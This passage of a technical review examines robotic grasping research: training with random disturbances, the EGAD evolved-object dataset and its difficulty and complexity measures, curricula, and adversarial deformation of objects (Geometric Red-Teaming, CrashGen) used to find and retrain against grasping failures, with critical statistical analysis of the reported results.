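Training with random shifts raised first-attempt success from 25% (5 of 20) to 60% (12 of 20) when a person moved the object. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.05. Pooling both policies trained with shifts gives stronger evidence, with 24 successes in 40 against 5 in 20 and a p-value of about 0.01. The robot reached the correct position beside the object in 80% of disturbed attempts, up from 30%, so the main improvement was in following the object to its new place.

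The undisturbed results are less clear. In simulation-only training, π0's first-attempt success rose from 45% to 60% with the shifts, a difference of three attempts. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about half the time. ACT went from one success to two. When the training data included human demonstrations, π0 scored 65% with the shifted simulation data and 70% with the demonstrations alone, although adding the simulation data helped it succeed within three attempts. The team did not report an undisturbed result for demonstrations combined with unshifted simulation data, which is needed to isolate the shifts' effect on undisturbed success.

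Even a real gain in nominal success might not come from practice at recovering. In the unshifted examples, the objects cluster near the centre of the workspace and mostly face one way, while the shifts spread them across the whole area and all orientations. A robot could learn to reach more places from that variety alone. The team could have separated the two effects by starting the objects in equally varied positions and leaving them still.

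Dong and colleagues used one robot and one family of sorting tasks, and the person in the disturbance test moved the targets much as the simulator had in training. The result is good evidence that practice with moving targets helps with moving targets, but weak evidence about whether it helps with stationary ones.

### Random forces on multi-fingered hands

A multi-fingered hand can respond to a push by moving its fingers, so practice with disturbances could teach it more than which grasp to choose. *Into My Arms* (2026) trains a simulated humanoid to carry a large ball or a person, with a one-in-ten chance of a push of 300 to 500 newtons at each time step. Without pushes, the robot hugs the ball with both hands together, but with them it learns to put one hand underneath and the other around the middle, although the reward has no term for a tighter hold. The pushes clearly change the grasp,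 but this does not establish whether the robot would drop the ball less often in ordinary carrying.

Atar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Hand Manipulation of Articulated Tools with Dexterous Robot Hands with Sim-to-Real Transfer*, trained a hand to open and close tools such as pliers without dropping them. During training, the simulator applies a force that changes a little at each step:

$$F_t=\mathrm{clip}(F_{t-1}+\Delta F_t,\;F_{\min},\;F_{\max})$$

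Here ΔF is a small random change, and the clip function keeps the force within fixed limits. A torque varies in the same way. Each force starts from the last one, so it can keep pulling the hand in one direction, whereas independent random pushes would largely cancel out. The forces also grow during training.

In simulation, the tool moved less under disturbance if the policy had trained with these forces. The tests on a real hand examined the value of touch and force sensing, so they do not show how much the training forces contributed.

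The results show that random forces alone are not enough for sim-to-real transfer. A policy with full information about the tool succeeded every time in simulation. The version for the real hand, which sensed only its own joint positions, succeeded every time with three tools, but in only 20% of attempts with a surgical clamp and 30% with pliers. Each figure comes from about ten attempts. Some of the drop may reflect the missing information rather than errors in the simulator. After the team added touch and motor-force sensing and trained a correction on fewer than 50 successful real attempts, the hand succeeded every time with all five tools.

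Other projects routinely apply random disturbances during training. *RFS* (2026) applies them to each joint every two to five steps. *Mana* (2026), which also concerns hand-held tools, describes the strength of the random forces as important for collecting robust training data. In *Closing the Reality Gap*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a five-fingered hand to catch falling objects while external disturbances acted on them.

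An earlier version of that work, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), reports a real-robot ablation, a test that removes one ingredient and measures the result. The hand had to keep rotating a cube by quarter turns, with ten trials per version. It averaged 25.1 successful turns in a row with full touch sensing and 1.1 without any. The ablations covered sensors and rewards, so there is no comparable figure for the disturbances.

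Some studies test a disturbance on real hardware but don't vary it in training. In *Robust Dexterous Grasping of General Objects*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced RobustDexGrasp and tested it by placing a 250-gram weight at a random point on objects the hand had picked up. Across 30 printed objects in five positions each, success fell from 92% to 84%. With DexGraspNet, an earlier method, it fell from 61% to 48%.

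Zhang and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to training with random friction and motor settings. But their policy also adjusts its fingers continuously, whereas DexGraspNet executes a precomputed hand pose, and that difference alone could explain the result. Their simulated ablations removed parts of the learning procedure, such as the phase guided by rewards, so they do not isolate the effect of the randomization.

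*Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025) reports success rates of 62.3% for grasping and reaching, 80% for lifting a box and 52.5% for passing an object between hands. It uses pictures to illustrate the robot's resistance to knocks, pulls, pushes and drags, but these don't show how often the robot failed.

### When practice with faults lowers ordinary success

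*DexFormer 2.0* (2026) directly compares training with and without a disturbance, but only in simulation. The disturbance is a hand fault that keeps one joint's target at zero from the start of the attempt. The policy controls 18 robots it trained on and six it did not.

Without fault training, a fault lowered success on the familiar robots from 89.01% to 81.74%, a loss of 7.27 percentage points. Training with the same faults reduced that loss to 5.12 points, but it also lowered success on the six unfamiliar robots from 51.18% to 34.75%. The developers therefore left fault training out of the final policy.

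Measurements in this case showed that training with a disturbance made a policy slightly better at handling that disturbance and much worse elsewhere. However, the case involved a stuck finger and an unfamiliar robot, which are different from a tug on an object and an unfamiliar object.

An optimized opponent can also improve grasps before any policy is trained. *Adversarial Game-Theoretic Algorithm for Dexterous Grasp Synthesis* (2025) computes a hand pose by playing a game in which one side places the fingers and the other moves the object to escape. The method succeeded in 75.78% of simulated grasps, an improvement of 27.40% over the same method without the game. Unlike most work on multi-fingered hands, it searches for the object's best escape. But it uses the opponent to compute each grasp rather than to train a policy, so the result doesn't show what a learned policy would gain.

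### Recovery without a disturbance in training

Robots can also learn to recover without anything pushing them. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (Xu, Sun and Zou, 2026) starts training with the simulated hand already close to a good grasp, then gradually moves the starting point back, with the fingers more open, the hand further away and the object in a less predictable place. The policy learns what to do from many intermediate positions, including ones that resemble those after a failed grasp.

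The version intended for real robots succeeded in 88% of simulated trials on 5,031 held-out objects. About 19% of those successes came after a failed first attempt, so retries added roughly 17 percentage points to the success rate. For the three earlier policies in the same comparison, at most 0.8% of successes came from a retry. Xu and colleagues also show the policy recovering on a physical robot, but only in image sequences.

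RobustDexGrasp, one of those earlier policies, succeeded on 62% of attempts in this comparison, although its developers had reported 97% on their own simulated objects. The two tests used different objects and rules for success. RobustDexGrasp's developers required a lift of 10 centimetres held for five seconds, while Xu and colleagues required 18 centimetres held for more than two seconds.

A faster controller can also make a robot more robust without changing its training. In *What is the Better Curriculum* (2026), a person pushed a cup sideways with a stick while a real robot was holding it. The learned policy kept hold of the cup in 11 of 20 trials. When a fast automatic reflex controlled the gripper and the same policy moved the arm, the robot kept hold in all 20 (p ≈ 0.001). The policy commits to several actions at a time, so it cannot tighten the grip immediately when the cup starts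 to slip. Training against an adversary might teach the policy to choose a firmer hold in advance, but would not remove that delay.

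## Object sets evolved to span a range of difficulty

An object's shape alone can make a grasping policy fail. Training on difficult shapes, or working up to them from easy ones, requires many objects and a measure of how hard each one is to grasp. The Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset (EGAD), which Morrison and colleagues released in 2020, contains 2,331 computer-generated shapes, labelled by complexity and by how hard they should be to grasp with a two-fingered gripper.

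### How the shapes evolve

Each shape starts as a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network. The network takes a point's coordinates and its distances from the centre and from each axis, and outputs a single number. The program evaluates the network at every point of a 25 × 25 × 25 grid and counts a point as solid if the number passes a threshold. For example, a network that uses only the distance from the centre produces a ball, and adding a sine wave along one axis gives the ball ridges. The program then smooths the surface, keeps the largest connected piece and removes features too thin to print.

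New shapes come from altering these networks. The program adds or removes nodes and connections, changes their weights, or combines parts of two networks.

Morrison and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search that fills a grid with solutions instead of looking for a single best one. Their grid has 25 levels of complexity and 25 of difficulty, and each of its 625 cells can hold four shapes. A search that kept only the hardest shapes might end up with many versions of the same awkward object.

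The search places the shapes from 100 random networks in the grid cells that match their complexity and difficulty. It then draws 100 networks from the grid, alters them and places the new shapes the same way. If a cell holds more than four shapes, the search discards the least distinctive one, judged by its average distance from the ten most similar shapes anywhere in the grid. After 2,000 rounds, it has tried 200,000 shapes. The search uses difficulty only to assign shapes to cells, so it keeps unusual easy shapes as readily as unusual hard ones.

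### The difficulty measure

To rate a shape's difficulty, the program samples 100 antipodal grasps, in which the two fingers press on roughly opposite parts of the surface. It computes a version of the Ferrari-Canny quality for each grasp and takes the 75th percentile, the value that a quarter of the grasps exceed. Lower values mean harder objects, and the grid runs from 0.004 down to 0.0005.

The 75th percentile of grasp quality depends on how common good grasps are, but a robot needs only one. Suppose one object has 20 excellent grasps and 80 poor ones, while another has 30 fair grasps and 70 poor ones. The 75th percentile is a poor grasp for the first object and a fair one for the second, so the first counts as harder. Yet a policy that reliably finds the best grasp would do better on the first.

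Difficulty also depends on size, and Morrison and colleagues found that the effect varies by shape. They scale every object so that the smallest side of its bounding box is at most 80% of the gripper's maximum opening. The difficulty labels may no longer hold if a later study changes the objects' size or uses another kind of hand.

### The complexity of a cube

The complexity measure uses the corners, or vertices, of the triangular mesh that represents the surface. At each vertex j, the program adds up the angles φ of the triangles that meet there and subtracts the sum from a full turn:

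$$\Phi_j = 2\pi - \sum_i \phi_i$$

This angular deficit is zero where the surface is flat, positive at a peak and negative at a saddle. The program sorts the deficits into 512 bins and computes the entropy of the result, where p_b is the share of vertices in bin b:

$$H = -\sum_b p_b \ln p_b$$

The entropy is zero if all the vertices have the same deficit, and it grows as the deficits spread over more values.

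A plain cube has eight vertices. Three right angles meet at each, so every deficit is 2π − 3π/2 = π/2. All the vertices fall into one bin, so H = 0.

Now split each face into four squares. The cube has the same shape, but its mesh has 26 vertices: the 8 corners, 12 at the middles of the edges and 6 at the centres of the faces. Four right angles meet at each of the 18 new vertices, so their deficits are zero. The entropy becomes

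$$H = -\tfrac{8}{26}\ln\tfrac{8}{26} - \tfrac{18}{26}\ln\tfrac{18}{26} \approx 0.62$$

in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Splitting each face into nine squares lowers it to 0.41, and splitting it into a hundred lowers it to 0.07. The measure therefore depends on the mesh as well as the shape.

This matters less within EGAD, where every mesh comes from the same process at the same resolution, than when the measure is used to compare EGAD with laser scans or with models that people drew for other purposes.

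### What the search produced

The grid has room for 2,500 shapes, and the search filled 93% of it. The gaps are mostly at the extremes, where a shape would have to be very simple but hard to grasp, or very complex but easy.

Morrison and colleagues placed two older collections in the same grid. Dex-Net 2.0, a set of 1,497 models for training grasping networks, covers 37% of it. Many of its models are simple containers and fruits, or nearly identical aircraft and chairs. The YCB set of household objects covers only 3%, but that is the most it could cover, because the comparison used scans of only 78 objects and the grid has 2,500 places. The average diversity score is 0.19 for both EGAD and YCB and 0.11 for Dex-Net 2.0.

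On the project page, Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2020) divide the shapes into 2,282 for training and 49 for evaluation. The evaluation objects form a 7 × 7 grid, labelled by letter for difficulty and by number for complexity, from A0 (easiest and simplest) to G6 (hardest and most complex). Any laboratory can print the same 49 objects, whereas most earlier studies tested on household items that other laboratories could not match.

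### Computed difficulty on real robots

To test GG-CNN, a robot made 20 real attempts to grasp each of these 49 objects, 980 in total. This network takes a depth image and estimates the quality, angle and width of a top-down grasp at every pixel. The robot had to lift the object and hold it 40 centimetres above the table.

Overall, 58% of grasp attempts succeeded, including 69% of those on the seven easiest objects and 40% of those on the seven hardest. The formula predicts real difficulty to some extent, but some objects were much easier or harder to grasp than it predicted.

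Objects C1, D1 and E0 are simple shapes in the rows of easy to medium difficulty, yet GG-CNN often failed on them. It sets the depth of a grasp from the surface at the grasp's centre, so the fingers often closed too high on rounded objects. It also tends to grasp across an object's long axis, which puts the fingers on E0's sloping sides, although the flat ends offer a stable hold. Morrison and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few objects of this kind.

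The robot grasped objects E5, F4, F5 and G3 much more successfully than expected from their labels. GG-CNN predicts how far to open the gripper, which let it take narrow holds on parts of F5 and G3. The spiky surface of E5 should make it hard to hold between rigid fingers, but the robot's soft silicone fingertips moulded around the spikes. The formula does not account for either advantage.

Prew, Breckon and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Gaussian Grasp Maps for Generative Grasping Models*, repeated the 980 attempts with a cheaper arm and a different network, and reached 77% success. Success again fell towards the harder rows, though only slightly. Some of the objects that caused trouble were different. B3 and D4 had low success rates because the network chose grasps in which the wide gripper plates hit the object.

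The network had trained on Jacquard, a simulated collection of more than 11,000 objects, whereas GG-CNN had trained on the Cornell dataset, which has only 885 images. The arm, gripper, camera position and network also differed, so the more varied training data may not explain the higher score. Prew and colleagues warn that the two results are not directly comparable.

### Hard shapes without an opponent

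EGAD's search used a formula to estimate how hard each shape is to grasp, and never ran a grasping policy. Unlike shapes optimized against a particular policy, the resulting objects are not tied to the weaknesses of one network, so they make a fair common test. But a policy that trains on them may spend much of its time on shapes it can already grasp.

The robot tests also did not measure how useful EGAD is as training data, because neither network had trained on it. Morrison and colleagues left the effect of diverse training shapes to future work.

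Jiang, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robotic Grasping Ability Through Deep Shape Generation*, argue that EGAD is suitable only for testing, because its shapes are so unlike real ones that a network would learn less from them than from real shapes. Srinivas, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *GraspFactory*, also describe the shapes as unrepresentative of real objects. Neither team trained a network on EGAD to test this.

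### Training on EGAD in simulation

*MISCGrasp* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It trained VGN, an existing network that predicts grasps from a three-dimensional map of the scene, separately on two datasets with the same number of scenes and labelled grasps. One dataset used only the mostly regular objects that VGN's developers had used, and the other mixed some of those objects with EGAD objects. The table shows the share of objects that a simulated gripper removed.

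| Test | Trained on EGAD and VGN's objects | Trained on VGN's objects only |
|---|---|---|
| Single EGAD objects in three sizes | 72% | 68% |
| Piles of EGAD and other irregular objects | 48.7% | 36.8% |
| Piles of regular objects | 50.6% | 47.6% |
| Regular objects packed upright | 82.6% | 77.3% |

The largest gain, 12 percentage points, was on piles of objects like those in the EGAD training data. On regular objects, which are closer to everyday use, the gains were three and five points, so adding EGAD shapes did not make the network worse at clearing them. The training mix still contained regular objects, so these results do not refute the objection by Jiang's team, which concerns training on EGAD shapes alone.

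The single-object result is weak evidence, because the published percentages correspond to 106 and 100 objects removed out of 147, a gap that could easily be chance. The result also depends on the measure used. On the 39 hardest objects, adding EGAD shapes to the training set raised the number of objects removed from 19 to 21, but lowered the success rate per attempt from 79% (19 of 24) to 70% (21 of 30).

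The two training sets differed in scaling as well as shape. Fan and colleagues scaled the EGAD objects at random, from 0.65 to 1.7 times the gripper's opening, but did not scale the objects in the set without EGAD shapes. To grasp objects wider than the gripper's opening, a network must learn to pinch edges and protrusions, and the piles of irregular objects in the test had the same random scaling. Scaling VGN's own objects might alone have produced much of the gain.

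The team's real-robot tests compare networks rather than training objects, so they do not settle the matter. The robot picked up 12 of 15 printed EGAD objects with the team's own network and 9 with VGN.

### Household objects can be harder

Chen, Xu and Agrawal (2021), in *A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation*, trained a simulated five-fingered hand to turn an object to a requested orientation. One set of policies trained on the 2,282 EGAD training shapes and another on 78 YCB household objects. The team then tested each on the other's objects, with these success rates when the hand faced upwards:

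| Training objects | Tested on EGAD | Tested on YCB |
|---|---|---|
| EGAD | 96.0% | 68.8% |
| YCB | 96.4% | 80.4% |

The policies trained on 78 household objects did as well on EGAD as those trained on EGAD itself. However, the EGAD-trained policies did about 12 points worse on household objects than policies trained on them. Some of that gap is the usual drop in performance on unfamiliar objects, but the household-trained policies showed no such drop on EGAD.

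Chen and colleagues suggest that the objects' proportions are the likely reason. The household set includes knives, forks and other long, thin objects, which caused 60% of the failures they examined. EGAD's objects vary widely in complexity and computed difficulty, filling almost all of its grid, but they vary less in the ratio of length to width.

The team also trained separate policies to lift objects from a table, which is closer to grasping than turning an object in the hand is. These policies succeeded 97.8% of the time on EGAD objects and 90.1% on household objects, each tested on the set it was trained on. Shapes that are hard to grasp with two fingers were apparently easy to lift with five, so EGAD's difficulty labels do not carry over to another hand.

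### Generated shapes and a real-world gain

Jiang and colleagues report the only comparison here in which adding generated shapes to the training data raised success on a real robot, though they used shapes they had generated themselves. They trained a neural network to compress each object into 128 numbers and rebuild its shape from them. Averaging the numbers for two objects gives a shape between them. The team started with 200 ordinary object models and added 409 blends.

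A robot then made ten attempts on each of eight everyday objects with each version of the grasping network. The success rate rose from 68% to 86%.

The team generated 190 shapes from models with unusual shapes and 219 from models with high "graspness", the share of sampled grasps that are stable. It chose neither group for being hard to grasp. Models with high graspness are easy to grasp, and the team used them because the original set contained few. If the gain is real, it supports adding kinds of objects that the training set lacks, including easy ones.

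The second network trained on three times as many shapes, which could also explain the gain. There was no comparison with 409 extra ordinary models. Each object was also in the same pose for all ten attempts, so those attempts were far from independent.

### Easy objects first

Because the objects are labelled by difficulty, a robot could be trained on a curriculum that starts with row A and works up to row G. *GloCAL* (Kurkcu, Acar and colleagues, 2022) came closest to testing this, using a simulated arm and the 49 evaluation objects.

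The method orders objects by the policy's success rate instead of EGAD's labels. In each round, it tries the current policy 100 times on every object not yet learned, groups the objects by success rate and selects the group with the highest average. It trains first on the middle object of that group, then uses the resulting policy as the starting point for the group's other objects and for the next round. An object counts as learned when the arm succeeds in more than 75 of 100 attempts.

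The team ran each method ten times, starting from a policy trained on A0. GloCAL eventually learned all 49 objects in every run. A random order reached 41, and two versions of an existing curriculum method, which favours tasks where performance is changing fastest, reached 41 and 42. Extra training time did not help them.

GloCAL saves separate policies for different objects, so these results do not mean that one policy could grasp all 49. Training in random order kept updating a single policy, so the two methods differed in more than object order. The existing curriculum method could also save several policies and still fell short, which suggests that saving them is not enough on its own.

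When Kurkcu and colleagues also tried choosing the group at random instead of taking the easiest, the arm learned only 10 objects. They conclude that starting with hard objects leaves the policy without the skills it needs later. But the arm learned 41 objects when it trained on single objects in random order, so a poor order cannot by itself explain the low result.

The experiment also has no held-out objects. The policy receives a code that identifies which of the 49 objects it faces, and no code exists for a new object. The result concerns learning a fixed set of objects efficiently, and the team did not test whether the order improves grasping of other objects.

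Later projects have used EGAD mainly as a source of varied objects. *ManiSkill2*, a simulated benchmark from 2023, has a picking task with 1,600 EGAD training objects and 150 held-out ones. The training data for *EquiDexFlow* (2026), a method for multi-fingered hands, include shapes labelled A0 to G6. These labels match those of the 49 objects in EGAD's evaluation set, so those objects would not be new to a policy trained on all of these data.

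In *MoDex*, Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated hand to pick up two objects at once. They used three EGAD objects from each of 24 difficulty categories, in no particular order. The policy did better on unfamiliar objects after training on these 72 than after training on 18 objects from other sets, but the training sets differed in both the number and type of objects. On a real robot, the method picked up both objects in 55% of attempts when they lay close together and 45.5% when they lay apart. They did not compare the training sets on the real robot.

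As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested on a real robot whether a policy grasps better when trained on EGAD's objects from easy to hard than when trained on the same objects in random order.

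## Shapes found by attacking a policy and then used to retrain it

EGAD rates its shapes with a formula, but a search can instead test each shape on a grasping policy and keep the ones that make it fail. This is called red-teaming, a term from computer security, and training the policy on those failures is called blue-teaming. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked policies for grasping, opening drawers and inserting plugs, but retrained only the plug policies.

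Their method, Geometric Red-Teaming (GRT), deforms an ordinary object until the policy can no longer handle it. The result is a CrashShape. GRT plays the adversary's half of the minimax game:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\; S(\pi,\,D_\theta(M))$$

Here M is the original object, D_θ(M) is the object after deformation θ, and S is the success rate of the policy π. The policy stays frozen during the search, which covers only deformations that leave the object plausible.

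### Bending an object smoothly

GRT changes an object's shape by moving a few chosen corners of its triangular mesh, the handle points, while holding others, the anchor points, in place. The rest of the surface follows. For example, pulling handle points on the rim of a bowl outwards widens the bowl without tearing it. Moving every corner at random would crumple the surface.

To make the surface follow smoothly, the program gives each triangle a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how the triangle should stretch and turn. It then finds the corner positions V that fit all these matrices best:

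$$V^*=\arg\min_V\;\lVert LV-\nabla^{T}AJ\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert K_aV-T_a\rVert^2$$

In the first term, LV measures how each corner sits relative to its neighbours, and ∇ᵀAJ is the arrangement that the matrices J specify. In the second, K_a selects the anchors, T_a gives the positions where they should stay, and λ sets how firmly they are held there. The program adjusts the matrices step by step until the handles reach their targets. Neighbouring triangles share corners, so their shapes must fit together, which spreads the change over the surface.

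GRT uses ChatGPT-4o, a model that reads both images and text, to choose the handles. It marks about 25 well-spread points on the object, draws the object from four sides, and gives the model the drawings and coordinates. It first prompts the model for groups of points that would change the shape in a meaningful way, then has it rank the groups, giving priority to shapes that resemble real objects and then to shapes likely to defeat the policy. The model did poorly on USB plugs, which it had probably seen little of in training, so the team also chose handles manually.

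### Searching with a frozen policy

The attacked policy is Contact-GraspNet, a published network that proposes full gripper poses from a point cloud. For each deformed object, the simulator runs 64 grasp attempts, each with the object shifted by up to 2 centimetres and turned by up to 45 degrees. Six simulated depth cameras supply the point cloud, and the robot carries out the highest-ranked grasp that passes some geometric checks. After lifting the object, the robot jerks the gripper 10 centimetres sideways and back. The attempt fails if the object slips at any point.

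Contact-GraspNet takes each new shape as input and can predict a new grasp for it. A CrashShape is therefore an object on which the network's top-ranked grasp is bad, even if a good grasp exists elsewhere on the surface.

The simulator returns only a success rate and gives no hint about which change of shape would lower it. GRT therefore searches by trial and error:

1. It draws ten random sets of handle movements.
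2. It picks half the handles in each set and moves them a little further at random.
3. It deforms the object accordingly and measures the policy's success rate on each of the ten shapes.
4. It keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and copies them to fill the ten places again.
5. After ten rounds, it returns the most damaging shape it has met.

Moving only half the handles preserves most of a promising shape while the search refines a detail, such as the slope of a surface where the fingers press. For each object, the search uses about 100 shapes and 6,400 simulated grasps, which takes between half an hour and four hours on one graphics card.

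### How far grasping success fell

Goel and colleagues attacked Contact-GraspNet by deforming 22 household objects from the YCB set, each of which it could grasp at least 25% of the time beforehand. The table shows the average relative drop in success for different ways of choosing and moving the handles.

| Choice of handles | How the handles moved | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Optimized | 76.3% |
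| ChatGPT-4o | Optimized, small movements only | 58.3% |
| ChatGPT-4o | Random | 65.1% |
| Random | Optimized | 68.4% |
| Random | Random | 63.3% |
| All candidate points | Optimized | 71.4% |
| People | Optimized | 63.4% |

These are relative drops. An object that the robot grasped 60% of the time would fall to about 14% after a drop of 76.3%.

Luck also accounts for part of the drops, because each is the worst result among many noisy measurements. If deformation had no effect and every shape's true success rate were 60%, the lowest of 100 rates measured over 64 attempts each would typically be about 45%, a relative drop of a quarter. Retesting each final shape on fresh attempts would remove this bias. The drop for Contact-GraspNet is much too large to be entirely luck, but the true drops are probably smaller than the published ones.

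Random handle movements did most of the damage that optimized ones did, coming within about 11 points of the full method. Like the optimized result, the 65.1% figure comes from the worst of many shapes tried, so it does not describe a typical random deformation. Contact-GraspNet seems to be vulnerable to many different deformations, and an attacker does not need much skill to find one.

The search limited to small movements caps the average distance that the handles travel. If a proposal exceeds the cap, the program shrinks all its movements by the same factor. The cap still allows one large movement, because with five handles and a cap of 4 millimetres, one handle could move 20 millimetres while the others stayed still.

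Goel and colleagues also used EGAD's entropy measure of complexity to check how much the shapes had changed. The median increase was 0.041 in the full search and 0.002 with small movements only. The measure depends on local curvature, so it would barely change if a bottle became too wide for the gripper. The small increases show that the search didn't cover objects in spikes, but they are weak evidence that the changes were subtle.

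The team printed a mustard bottle and a screwdriver, each in its original form and as one CrashShape, and tried to grasp each print 20 times with a Franka arm. Success fell from 80% to 30% for the bottle, which tended to slip, and from 90% to 35% for the screwdriver, where the robot chose a bad grasp pose. Drops that large would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.004 and 0.001 by Fisher's exact test). These results also avoid the bias of the simulated ones, because the team chose the shapes before testing them on the robot. The robot used one camera instead of the simulator's six, so the weakness isn't limited to the simulated set-up. But two printed shapes are too few to show how often a CrashShape found in simulation also makes a real robot fail.

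### An attack on one grasp

*AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) also deforms objects, but it attacks a particular grasp and does not use the policy in the search. The method searches for shapes that lower both lift capability and the Ferrari-Canny measure of grasp quality. Lift capability is the ratio of the object's weight to the squeezing force needed to hold it up. A further term penalizes rough surfaces. The search can lower lift capability by shifting the centre of mass away from the fingers, so that gravity twists the object, and can lower grasp quality by tilting the surface where the fingers press.

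The benchmark has 20 objects, with grasps for two-fingered and three-fingered grippers. One simulated test measures the largest sideways or vertical force that a grasp withstands while holding a one-kilogram object. For two-fingered grasps, the average of the published figures fell from about 33 newtons to 22. The force fell for 16 of the objects but rose slightly for three, including the mustard bottle, so lowering the computed scores did not always weaken the grasp.

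In a physical test, Wang and colleagues printed the original and deformed versions of two objects and weighted them to one kilogram with lead balls. The gripper lifted both originals and dropped both deformed copies. The paper does not report the number of trials.

AdvGrasp keeps the grasp fixed while the object changes, so the robot never sees the new shape and chooses another grasp. A bottle that can't be held around its middle might still be easy to pick up by the neck. Such shapes are useful for studying why a grasp fails, but they may be poor training material for a policy that can grasp elsewhere. Wang and colleagues did no retraining and leave defences to future work.

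### Retraining on deformed plugs

GRT's retraining experiments used a robot that pushes a USB plug into a socket. The attack had produced plugs that turned in the gripper when they touched the socket. Goel and colleagues trained a separate copy of the policy on each of two of these CrashShapes, together with the original plug. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and stopped early to limit overfitting. The policy receives the positions of the arm and the socket but no image of the plug.

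They also retrained a version that takes a point cloud as input, this time on five CrashShapes at once. Each simulated rate comes from 128 trials and each real one from 40.

| Plugs used in retraining | Success on them in simulation | Success on them on the real robot | Original plug in simulation | Original plug on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrashShape 1 and original | 25.0% → 87.8% | 22.5% → 90% | 96% → 87.5% | 90% → 85% |
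| CrashShape 2 and original | 45.0% → 93.8% | 55% → 82.5% | 96% → 96.0% | 90% → 95% |
| Five CrashShapes and original, with point cloud | 31.3% → 81.3% | not tested | 86% → 87.3% | not tested |

The gains on the deformed plugs are large, and they carried over to the real robot without further training. Even the smallest gain on the real robot, from 22 to 33 successes in 40 attempts, would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.02). The team printed the same simplified geometry that the simulator used, which probably helped the simulated and real results agree.

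After retraining on CrashShape 1, the success rate on the original plug fell from 96% to 87.5% in simulation, although Goel and colleagues describe performance on that plug as preserved. If each rate comes from 128 independent trials, two equally good policies would differ by that much in only 1–2% of comparisons. The real robot's drop from 36 successes to 34 is too small to confirm or refute a decline.

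This kind of loss would make sense for a policy that cannot see the plug. Unless it can infer the plug's shape from the arm's motion, it has to use much the same movements for both shapes, and movements that suit a deformed plug may suit the original less well. The version with a point cloud can adapt its movements to the shape, and it lost nothing. However, the policy retrained on CrashShape 2 also lost nothing, so the loss may depend on the particular shape.

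The retrained policies were tested only on deformed plugs they had trained on. Neither the real-robot table nor the simulation results show how a policy retrained on CrashShape 1 performs on CrashShape 2, or the reverse. Those tests would be a small version of Vinitsky and colleagues' swap test. Without them, we can't rule out that each policy learned to insert only two particular plugs.

The team could also have run GRT again on the retrained policies, which would have supplied a new adversary in a few hours of computing. GRT followed by retraining is a single round, and the agent in the earlier experiment by Gleave's team survived one such round but lost when the attack was repeated.

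### CrashGen

Retraining a grasping policy would need CrashShapes of many different objects, but GRT takes half an hour to four hours to attack each one. Attacking all 2,282 of EGAD's training shapes would take one graphics card between seven weeks and a year.

*Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (Goel, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, replaces most of the search with a diffusion model called CrashGen. A diffusion model starts from random numbers and refines them in steps until they resemble its training examples, which for CrashGen are the damaging deformations that GRT found in earlier runs. Given the point cloud of a new object, CrashGen proposes a deformation in seconds, and the mesh-bending method described above then produces the shape. In simulation, it generated variants that made the policy fail for more than 80% of held-out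 objects.

Goel then retrained Contact-GraspNet on a mixture of the original objects and CrashGen's variants. Compared with retraining on the originals alone, this improved grasp success on objects the network had not been trained on by up to 21% in simulation and up to 30% on a real robot. Unlike the plug experiments, this one tested grasping directly. The comparison is also fairer than one with the network before retraining, because both versions had extra training.

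The thesis abstract leaves out details needed to judge how relevant the result is to ordinary grasping. It does not specify whether the gains are in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. From a starting rate of 60%, a gain of 30 points would lead to 90%, while a relative gain of 30% would lead to 78%. The gains are also given as "up to" figures, so they are the best of several results.

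The abstract also does not specify whether the held-out objects were deformed. If they were not, the 30% is a gain in nominal success and would be among the strongest evidence that an adversary can improve everyday grasping. If CrashGen had deformed them, the policy was facing the same kind of attack it had trained on, applied to new objects. That would still go beyond the plug experiments, but it would provide little evidence of how often the robot picks up ordinary objects.

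The abstract also doesn't give the number of trials, but the earlier tests on the Franka arm used 20 per object. With 20 trials, a rise of 30 percentage points on a single object, from 12 successes to 18, has a p-value of about 0.06. The evidence would be even weaker if that object were chosen as the best of several.

The abstract mentions only a comparison with the original meshes. Retraining on CrashGen's shapes adds variety as well as difficulty, and in the attack experiments random deformations were nearly as damaging as optimized ones. Without a comparison to a policy retrained on random deformations, it is unclear whether the gain comes from CrashGen's selection of damaging shapes.

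CrashGen is also an adversary that stops learning. It learned from failures found before the retraining, so the policy will be able to handle more and more of its shapes as it improves. Running GRT on the retrained policy and updating CrashGen with the results would make the shapes difficult again, but each update would require some of the slow search that CrashGen was built to avoid.

### Training on failures that keep coming back

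Adversarial methods can also find hard cases without generating new shapes. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) predict which changes in lighting, clutter or object position will make a robot fail, then collect more training data under those conditions. This raised baseline performance two- to sevenfold. As with CrashShapes and the grasp scorer of Murali and colleagues, the training data target the weaknesses of a particular system.

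Unni Krishnan, Rengarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations in Virtual Reality*, applied the idea to whole grasps and tested the result on new objects, though only in simulation. They start with a policy that imitates Contact-GraspNet, then train it by reinforcement learning over about 614,000 grasp attempts, with a reward that depends mainly on whether the object rises. The program records the exact object and pose for each failure and tries the case again later. After four failed retries, it sets the case aside.

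Three training runs produced 600 such cases. Unni Krishnan and colleagues retried each one six times with the finished policies, and 120 succeeded every time while 153 succeeded at most once. About three quarters of the apparent weaknesses were therefore not persistent, and a team that retrained on everything its search found would have trained mostly on grasps the policy could often manage.

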